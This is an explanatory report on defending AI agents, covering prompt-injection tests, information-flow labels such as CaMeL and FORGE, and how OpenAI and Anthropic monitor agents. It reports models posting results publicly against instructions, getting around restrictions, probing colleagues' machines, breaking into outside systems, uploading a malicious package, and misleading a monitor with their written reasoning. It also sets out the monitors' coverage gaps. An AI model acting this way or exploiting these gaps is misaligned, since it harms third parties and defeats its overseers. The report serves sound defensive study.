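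The 7-billion-parameter judge shows that a model can use the missing fact when it is available. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the same information but scored both members of 108 pairs equally, so no threshold could separate them. The larger judge's result does not show how well it would work as a gate, because the result compares scores within each pair and a gate needs one threshold for all pairs. The records also stated the sources clearly, and Ray does not present the result as accuracy on real runs.

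Judges can also give too much weight to a false claim of authority. In a separate test, Ray added to each of 35 attacker goals a short statement that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this clearly raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Having software record where a request came from is therefore safer than having a model infer it from the text.

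### Aims that nobody wrote down

The user asks the assistant to draft a reply turning down Dana's offer, and the assistant sends it. The email passes the rules because Dana is an approved recipient and it contains no personal data. But the user wanted to think it over first, and the gate had no record of that. *HINTBench* has a category for agents that turn a tentative request into a commitment like this. In another of its examples, the user asks for a comparison of three hotels and the agent books one.

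*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) studies requirements that people expect an agent to meet but never state. For example, someone who asks a phone assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through. Silencing every call follows the instruction exactly but may not be what the person wanted.

An agent could ask when it is unsure, but *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incompletely specified tasks, found that they seldom ask when the constraints are unclear. The agents were also less likely to comply with unclear constraints. *AM-Bench* recommends that users say in advance which data an agent may read, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, although it did not test this advice. Companies often have such rules already, and the gates in the airline experiment could enforce a written cancellation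 policy. Someone using a personal assistant has probably written down much less.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Some of these problems appeared together in the internal OpenAI model that prompted Mowshowitz's objection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

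In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model submitted them on GitHub instead. In another incident, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately to an evaluation. In both cases, the model got around technical restrictions.

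The GitHub incident was partly a mistake about authority, since the model followed the benchmark's instructions over those of the people it was working for. It also shows why removing the result of an action may not undo the action's effects. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but several participants had already seen the new method and used it in their own entries.

OpenAI concludes more broadly that checking single actions is not enough for such a model. Its earlier controls blocked disallowed actions and asked the user about sensitive ones. But each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A model that works for days also has many more chances to find such a sequence.

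The company paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session for the user to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, but it did not publish counts. The replays could not reproduce the original runs exactly, because the model's behaviour varies and the reconstructions were imperfect.

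An action rated low severity can still be harmful in other circumstances. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop on a shared computing system, and it had no effect only because it timed out. In another, the model explored other running machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to access some that belonged to other employees.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but the record is short, and the company's tests had missed the model's earlier failures.

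### Labels that follow the data

The main technical response to these cases is information-flow control, which sets rules based on where data came from and what has happened to it since. The technique is much older than language models. The software labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as the data moves or changes, and blocks a tool call if any of its arguments has a label the rules forbid.

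*SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of label that matter for agents. A confidentiality label records how sensitive the data is, so that software can keep it from people without permission to read it. An integrity label indicates how far the data can be trusted, so that an unreliable source cannot determine something important. When a program combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and anything derived from both public and secret data counts as secret.

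Suppose the user writes, "Pay Dana the 80 euros I owe her. Her account number is in her last email." The assistant's rule for `transfer` requires both the account number and the amount to be trusted.

| Step | Data | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | 80 euros | Trusted |
| The assistant reads the email | The email's text | Untrusted |
| The assistant extracts the account number | The account number | Untrusted, because it came from the email |
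| The assistant proposes the transfer | The account number and 80 euros | Refused, because the account number is untrusted |

If the account number had come from the user's saved contacts, it would have been trusted, and the gate would have allowed the same transfer. A rule like this can separate the pairs in Ray's test if the software records the sources correctly.

The gate blocks the transfer whether Dana or an attacker wrote the account number. To pay a genuine request, the system has to make an exception. It could show the user the number and, if the user confirms it, treat it as trusted for this payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "endorsement" and the approved release of sensitive data "declassification". It also warns that proving where data came from does not prove it is safe or correct. An email from Dana's account may contain a typo, or an attacker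 who broke into the account may have sent it.

Language models make it harder to carry labels from inputs to outputs because a model reads everything in its prompt together, and software usually cannot tell which parts influenced a particular tool call. The cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the strictest labels of anything it has read. But then a single untrusted email would make every later payment untrusted, even unrelated ones. *APPA* (2026) describes how this can permanently block the rest of a task unless the system has a way to recover.

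### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. It builds on a design that the software developer Simon Willison proposed two years earlier. Willison (2025) explains both systems in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

Willison's design uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads those but cannot call tools. When the quarantined model extracts something from an email, the privileged model can refer to the result by name without reading it.

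The design has a weakness that the CaMeL researchers pointed out. An attacker's email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, and the privileged model will then use it. CaMeL therefore adds labels. The privileged model first writes the whole plan as a short program, which for the payment to Dana might be:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Dana")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
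transfer(recipient=account, amount=80)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each value came from. Because `account` comes from `email`, it inherits the email's untrusted label. CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, also record who may read each value. Before running `transfer`, the interpreter checks these labels against the policy, and it can ask the user to approve a recipient that fails the check.

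The plan also protects the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs but cannot add new branches. If the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no call to `transfer`, so no text in those transactions can cause a payment.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much the plan and the labels each contribute. They reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which combine 16 user requests with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan for the user's request would never include.

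| CaMeL on banking tasks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Label policies off, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Label policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| Label policies on, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Label policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks on this benchmark. The policies stopped the few that remained but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Stopping an attack that supplies a false account number to a payment already in the plan would depend much more on the labels, so the policies may be more valuable than they appear here.

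*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports similar results for AgentDojo's Slack tasks. CaMeL and a new system resisted all 105 attacks even without policies. Adding policies reduced the number of tasks the new system completed from 15 to 8 out of 21.

Policies reduce task completion because some legitimate requests require data flows that the policies forbid. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants untrusted data to determine a payment. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that can endorse particular data when it writes its plan, before it has read anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

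Both successful attacks came from the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user had authorized the agent to follow the file's payment instructions, their origin could not reveal the attack. Garby and colleagues found that evaluations of other systems reported the same case or other cases that labels cannot catch. They conclude that this limit applies to the whole approach.

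Labels can also get lost when agents work together. If one agent reads an attacker's text and includes it in a request to another, the second agent may treat the text as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when every agent runs CaMeL. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this approach as one of several attempts to maintain data restrictions across agents and tasks.

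Tracking information flow is easy to get wrong, even within one agent. If a program sends an email only when the user's balance is above 1,000 euros, the recipient learns something about the balance even though the email never mentions it. CaMeL handles the direct form of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found a variant that it missed. They built a system in the proof language Lean and proved that its tracking is sound apart from explicit exceptions such as endorsement.

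Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries that users will do this badly, or will approve everything after too many approval requests. In the Claude Code study, testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which suggests that the worry about approvals is reasonable.

### FORGE and the cost of strict labels

CaMeL requires an agent to plan in a particular way. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a monitor that works with existing agents. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE follows these arrows backwards to find everything the action depends on.

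For example, suppose an agent reads a document from an outside company and then a confidential internal file, and proposes an email to an external address. FORGE can block it with one rule:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule denies action a if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Further rules pass the `Tainted` and `HasSecret` labels from event to event, however long the chain. FORGE would allow the same email if the agent had read only the outside document. Because FORGE includes an arrow whenever one event may have influenced another, it can block an email that contains nothing from the confidential file.

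Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. They ran each defence five times, each time on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In all the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
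|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Only tools that a model selects from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with a strict label policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy comes from another system, FIDES. It prohibits any consequential call once the agent's context contains untrusted text, and any disclosure of confidential data to an unauthorised destination. The provenance policy instead checks, for each action, whether the user requested the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source, so an agent can read an untrusted email and still make a payment the user asked for. This nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, with about the same security.

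Limiting the agent to selected tools already prevented most attacks and left it able to complete 73.4% of ordinary tasks. Switching to the provenance policy lowered the attack success rate by about two percentage points, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 11 points. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

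AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's tool calls, even when FORGE blocks them. Without those cases, the provenance policy's attack success rate falls to 0.2%. The remaining successes occurred in the agent's final message, which FORGE did not check in this test.

Rules that take an agent's history into account can also help when there is no attacker. On simulated customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. For instance, the rules could compare a refund with the payment method the agent had looked up earlier.

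### Tether and commands with hidden effects

A call to `transfer` includes its recipient and amount, but the text of a terminal command may show little about its effects. A command that runs a program can read any number of files and contact any number of servers. Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed Tether for agents that act through terminal commands.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the computer's files and holds back its network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and translates them into simpler actions like "copy this file" or "upload that one". If these actions comply with the policy, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

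Sistla and colleagues illustrate the use of labels with a sensitive list of servers and a harmless report:

1. The agent uploads the report to an outside website. The report is public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. The agent copies the server list over the report. Tether allows the copy but changes the report's label to sensitive.
3. The agent runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks it, because the file now contains sensitive data.

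A check of the command's text would have to produce the same result both times. Tether would also block the upload if the agent had copied the list through several temporary files, because each copy inherits the label.

The researchers tested Tether on recordings of 344 runs with an attack and 1,590 without. They compared it with the judge from Claude Code's automatic mode, using Claude Sonnet 5.

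| Monitor | Attacked runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Claude Code's judge with default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Claude Code's judge with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The researchers left out runs with background processes or databases, for example, although Tether can block those outright. They also improved the policy by testing it on recordings from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison therefore favours Tether somewhat. Still, the judge's results suggest that giving a model exact rules does not ensure it applies them consistently. With Tether's policy, the judge blocked fewer harmless runs but missed more attacks.

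These tests do not measure task success, because a recorded agent cannot respond to a block, but the false blocks give some idea of how blocking would affect it. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not requested, and a user might well have wanted to stop those too. Another 17 involved commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files. Tether then treats the agent as having read those files and blocks later actions, even if the agent never used their contents.

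### What labels can and cannot settle

Labels work best against requests from someone without authority. They show who asked for the action or where its arguments came from, which was missing from the matched pairs. The main exception is when a user lets an untrusted source decide, as in the request to pay whatever a file specifies.

Tracking data, as Tether does, can prevent harm from a series of individually harmless steps only when the harm is a forbidden movement of data. Tether can follow a secret through any number of copies, but it would not stop the 12 invoice payments. A limit on their running total would. Neither method would stop the assistant from sending Mia the hamper, because the danger depends on what the facts mean together.

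Labels based on where data came from do little to protect against facts that change. The former supplier's address came from the user, so it would still count as trusted after another company had taken it over. The gate needs to check who controls the address just before sending, if that information is available.

Data labels can sometimes let a gate block a message without interpreting its content. If the assistant reads in a letter labelled as medical that someone starts chemotherapy on Monday, an email based on that letter inherits the label, and the gate can block it. But a message to the landlord could contain only information labelled as trusted and public and still be false. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model to judge such content, but the guarantee then depends on that model being right.

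Any system of rules still has the most difficulty with aims that nobody wrote down. Palumbo and colleagues say that if a policy leaves out a condition, FORGE cannot recover it. A rule that the assistant may send an email only when the user has asked it to could stop it from sending a draft, if the software interprets the request correctly. The rule would not help the person at the medical appointment, who never mentioned the emergency contacts.

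## Monitoring whole runs and stopping them in time

Each of the 12 invoice payments passed the gate, yet together they left too little for the rent. A monitor that reads the whole run could detect the falling balance. But judging a long run takes time, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime unless something makes it wait.

### What a monitor reads

The most direct evidence is the agent's tool calls, which show what it tried to do. Tool results show what happened next, such as a reply from the bank giving a balance of 600 euros. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this chain of thought may show why the agent made a payment. A monitor with access to the model's internals can also read its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

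The probe in Anthropic's newer jailbreak defence reads the model's activations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. It tried similar probes on three of the incidents. In each of the three, the probes flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, even when they scored only its actions and not the instructions. But these probes detect hacking of any kind, so they would probably also have stopped an exercise that stayed within its limits.

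A developer can judge a whole trajectory by giving a language model the transcript and a list of things to look for. Anthropic's list for its own agents includes serious violations of the user's intent, deliberate sabotage and attempts to make an agent harder to observe, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

Violations are harder to spot in long transcripts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports tests of two versions of a monitor on 20 difficult cases, with three attempts at each. One version gave its verdict immediately and the other reasoned first.

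| Test material | Detected, immediate verdict | Detected, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| The difficult cases alone | 90% | 87% |
| With 200,000 tokens of harmless text before | 68% | 63% |
| With 200,000 tokens before and 200,000 after | 5% | 32% |

Harmless text after the violation reduced detection the most. Anthropic points out that this test is less like its real system, which reads a run many times as it grows. The violation may therefore be near the end of the transcript on at least one reading. A monitor that reads a run only once, after it ends, does not have this advantage.

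### Holding, watching and reviewing

A check can act as a gate, holding an action until it reaches a verdict. It can also run alongside the agent and stop it when it finds a problem, or review the transcript after the run ends. The same judge can be used in all three ways, but only holding the action can prevent the first violation.

Suppose the payments assistant misreads a spreadsheet and starts paying the wrong suppliers 450 euros each, one every 5 seconds. A monitor running alongside it takes 20 seconds to judge the first wrong payment, and its stop signal takes another 12 seconds to reach the harness. By then, the assistant has made seven wrong payments, totalling 3,150 euros.

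If d is the delay between the first wrong action and the moment the stop takes effect, and t is the time between actions, the number of wrong actions completed is 1 + d/t, with d/t rounded down. The table also includes ten agents that work in parallel and together complete an action every half second.

| Delay before the stop | One action every 30 seconds | One every 5 seconds | One every half second |
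|---|---|---|---|
| Each action held for a verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 32 seconds | 2 | 7 | 65 |
| 10 minutes | 21 | 121 | 1,201 |

These numbers are for a monitor that catches the first wrong action. Often no single action is suspicious, and the monitor needs several to have enough evidence. With the 12 invoices, it might detect the problem only at the fourth payment. With the same 32-second delay and a payment every 5 seconds, ten payments would go through, leaving 1,500 euros, just enough to cover the rent. If the assistant paid an invoice every 3 seconds, all 12 would go through before the stop.

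Holding every action avoids this problem but slows the agent down. A check that takes 2 seconds adds almost 7 minutes to a run of 200 tool calls. An operator can reduce the delay by holding only actions that are hard to undo, such as transfers and emails, and monitoring the rest without holding them.

### OpenAI's monitoring of API requests

OpenAI offers a monitor that runs alongside agents built by outside developers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its documentation for the system, says that it checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences matter, for example when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions. For the models it covers, what it can do depends on how the developer's software sends requests:

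| Type of request | Monitored | Stopped automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, but the developer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Software can query OpenAI's models through the Responses API or the Chat Completions API. OpenAI can recognise a new request as part of a conversation it has flagged, and refuse it, if the software uses any of three features: persisted reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning available for later requests; a WebSocket, which is a connection that stays open between requests; or compaction, which shortens a long history so that the conversation can continue. Without these features, the monitor can still raise an alert, but the agent keeps running unless the developer's own software stops it.

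Even after an automatic stop, the developer may have to cancel pending actions. OpenAI runs the model, but the developer's harness carries out most of the tool calls. Suppose the model requests five transfers, and OpenAI blocks the conversation after the harness has completed two. OpenAI can refuse to generate another reply, but the harness already has the other three requests and has to cancel them itself. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop dispatching actions when they receive the error, and not to retry the workflow automatically.

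OpenAI also warns that an action may have finished before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo earlier actions. In its alerts, a `request_paused` value of true means that OpenAI registered a block. It does not confirm that the agent has stopped, so the developer has to check the tools' records.

After a stop, a person should compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. The alert may not help much, since it contains at most a category of concern. Even the category is sometimes missing if the customer has an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data. OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm can make the user lose the rest of the run.

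OpenAI says the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and it recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions. The documentation does not give a miss rate or typical delay, so a developer cannot estimate how many actions an agent would finish before being stopped.

### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic's main system for monitoring agents used by its own staff reviews the agents' actions after they have taken effect. One monitor reads the model's replies, including the written reasoning, and another also reads the history that led to each reply. A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the most worrying runs. Researchers then read about 50 runs a week.

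The monitors do not read everything. A security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the coverage as of that summer:

| Anthropic's internal traffic | Share read |
|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning from common agent harnesses | 100%, without the history |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5%, without the history |
| Potentially harmful tool calls from common coding agents | 25%, with the history |
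| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2%, with the history |
| Everything else | 0.02%, with the history, but not consistently |

A 25% sample covers more than a quarter of the actions, because each reading includes the earlier part of the run. If the system samples each eligible tool call independently, an action followed by k eligible calls appears in at least one reading with probability 1 − 0.75^(k+1). That is 96% for an action followed by ten such calls, but only 25% for the last action. Sampling is therefore most likely to miss a harmful action when the agent finishes right after it. It also relies partly on the monitor detecting a violation that has other text after it, which was the hardest condition in the length test.

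In the April report, the monitor that reads the history detected 92% of synthetic runs with dangerous behaviour when it gave an immediate verdict, and flagged 0.3% of ordinary internal traffic. When it reasoned first, it detected all of the dangerous runs and flagged 1% of ordinary traffic. A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking the system, and the monitor caught almost none of the runs that used their best strategy. When models devised the attacks, with varying amounts of information about this strategy, the monitor scored 14 out of 15.

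The second stage is necessary because violations are rare, but it also discards real ones. In April it removed 95% of the first stage's flags. When Anthropic hid five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four. It discarded two real incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. Anthropic thinks it discarded them because it focuses on paths to catastrophe. An operator who mainly wants to prevent ordinary damage would need a different filter.

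By August, the second stage was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the correct flags. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably fine if the losses are random, since a recurring problem would still show up. But if the filter consistently drops one kind of violation, people may not notice it even if it happens often.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about partial coverage. It expects that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance. In its example, a model attacks at each of n good opportunities with probability p. The probability of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n−1). This is highest when p = 1/n, where it approaches 37% as n grows, so the model is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice.

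This is correct, but it does not support the conclusion. At that value of p, the model never attacks in 37% of cases and attacks at least twice in only 26%. Among the cases with any attack, 58% have exactly one, and this share is even higher for a model that attacks less often. Repeated attacks become more likely than a single attack only when the model makes more than about 1.3 attacks on average. Anthropic's argument works for a model that misbehaves fairly often, but not for one that waits for a single good opportunity.

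Some agents were not monitored at all. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

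A monitor that has failed can also look like one that has found no violations. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for the outside contractors who rate its models' replies. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so there was no sign of trouble for eleven months and about 133 million exchanges. Regularly inserting known violations into live traffic, as Anthropic did with the five transcripts, would help reveal such a fault.

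### The transcripts that a first search missed

Reviewing transcripts after a run can uncover incidents that nobody noticed at the time, though it is too late to prevent them. Anthropic began reviewing its security-test transcripts on July 23, 2026, and identified three break-ins the next day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, the earliest break-in dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The review started two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

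The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To work quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

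Anthropic then ran a much wider search. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. It gives more confidence than the first search because it did not depend on knowing in advance which tests had internet access, but it still depended on Claude to judge millions of transcripts.

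The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a faster monitor, even one with an hour's delay, could have ended them early and prevented much of the harm. An hour's delay might still have been too long for the worst part of one run, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

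### When written reasoning misleads a monitor

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reveals something about why the model acts. In Anthropic's April tests, it often did. One test used SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task along with its main one. The monitor that reads only replies detected 96% of a stealthy selection of these runs from the reasoning alone, and 97% after Anthropic removed any direct discussion of the hidden goal. On synthetic reasoning about high-stakes actions, it detected 72%. It sometimes missed cases in which the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it.

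The PyPI incident shows how an agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic later gave the transcript to its offline monitor, the monitor accepted this claim and flagged only about 1% of the actions, which is about the share of ordinary traffic that an earlier version of the monitor flagged in April. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

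Further tests suggest that Mythos 5's stated belief did not explain its behaviour. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then ran the model again from that point. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but was about as likely to continue the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also gave single tool results, without the preceding reasoning, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real.

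However, removing the reasoning would have hidden another incident. An internal research model attacked outside systems, then concluded in its reasoning that they were real and described the harm it had caused. The offline monitor flagged this reasoning but none of the tool calls or results. Anthropic suggests the harm may have been hard to recognise from the rest of the transcript.

Claude Code's automatic mode offers a useful comparison because its judge does not read the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested it on the same incidents:

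| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1%, or about 50% without the reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Only those where the model described the harm |

The judge and the monitor had different instructions as well as different evidence, so the table does not isolate the effect of the reasoning. Anthropic had told auto mode's judge not to block normal security exercises, which may explain the 7%. Still, the results support running one check with the reasoning and one without it, and investigating when either raises an alarm, though this would also produce more false alarms.

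Training can make written reasoning less informative. Suppose a coding agent sometimes skips difficult tests, and training penalises any reasoning that mentions doing so. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer skipping tests, or by skipping them without mentioning it. A monitor that reads the reasoning would report an improvement in both cases.

Anthropic tries to avoid training on written reasoning for this reason, but in 2026 it found that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards. Mowshowitz warns that developers may also have a similar effect indirectly if they use a monitor's findings to decide how to train the next model, because they may gradually select for models whose reasoning does not trigger the monitor.

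Even without such pressure, models do not write down everything that influences them. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might have done harm. It acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Analysis of the model's activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Activations might one day be used to check written reasoning, but this evidence is too weak to rely on yet.

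### Human approval and alert review

Asking a person to approve an action also holds it until they answer, so if they recognise the problem, they can stop it before any wrong action is completed. But people approve most of what they see, and the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code study did so even with dangerous commands.

The main argument for replacing most approval requests with Claude Code's automatic mode is that its judge caught far more of the same commands than people did, although it also misses some violations. People would also have fewer decisions to make, so they may pay more attention to each.

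Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model could carry out attacks like those in the incidents without the user's knowledge, because automatic mode returns to the user after three blocks in a row. This safeguard depends on how often the judge blocks, since a judge that rarely recognises a problem will rarely trigger a return to the user. If each block were independent, the first return would come after an average of about 7 actions at the 66% block rate for Mythos 5, 11 actions at the 55% rate for Opus 4.7, and 3,100 actions at the internal model's 7% rate. Blocks probably cluster, so the real numbers would differ.

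When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run, the model often tried to get around a block with a similar action, and the judge blocked that too. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking its target after a block and went back to gathering information. In a real session, the user would probably have seen a request from Mythos 5 fairly quickly, but would still have had to refuse it.

People who review alerts can also make the wrong decision, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers could make the same mistake with any agent monitor whose alerts are mostly false alarms.

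Someone who accepts that an alert is real must still decide how to respond. Anthropic staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack and discuss how much effort to spend on it. According to Anthropic, they may reverse the behaviour's effects, search for similar cases, add a safeguard and change how they train later models. They are less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. Anthropic has not measured how well these investigations work, but it expects them to catch blatant misbehaviour more reliably than subtle cases with ambiguous evidence.

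## Sandboxes, permissions and the actions that no check sees

A gate or monitor can stop a bad action only if it recognises it. Containment removes the means to carry out certain actions, so it works even when nothing recognises the problem. If the payments assistant has a separate account holding only 500 euros, it cannot spend more than that, even if the gate has a bug. It can still send all 500 to the wrong person, because containment does not distinguish between actions within the limit.

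### Four limits on the payments assistant

Suppose the assistant can also run short scripts, for example to add up the invoices in a spreadsheet. Four common kinds of containment would restrict it as follows:

| Limit | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only the permissions the job needs | Deleting the user's mail or applying for a loan | Emailing or paying the wrong person |
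| Scripts run in isolation | A script reading or damaging the user's other files | Paying a total that the script got wrong |
| Connections only to approved servers | Uploading data directly to an unknown server | Sending the same data by email |
| Bank credentials kept outside the sandbox | Copying the credentials and using them elsewhere | Requesting a wrong payment in the normal way |

The first limit applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Every program and user should have only the privileges necessary for the job, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The necessary privileges can change from task to task. For instance, the assistant doesn't need `transfer` while summarising the week's email. In the FORGE experiments, limiting the agent to tools selected for the user's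 request alone prevented most attacks.

Training can also make a model less likely to use permissions it doesn't need. Tu and Tu (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. In a follow-up study with 400 tasks, the rate at which it exceeded the authority a task required fell by 7 percentage points. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not as a replacement for them.

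A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each component a limited view of the files, limited network access and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. The assistant's script could run in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the spreadsheet and is deleted afterwards. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents like Codex run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, so one task cannot contaminate another.

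File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code with both. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's secret keys. Anthropic warns that without file limits, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The operating system enforces the limits on every program a command starts, and network traffic goes through a proxy server outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

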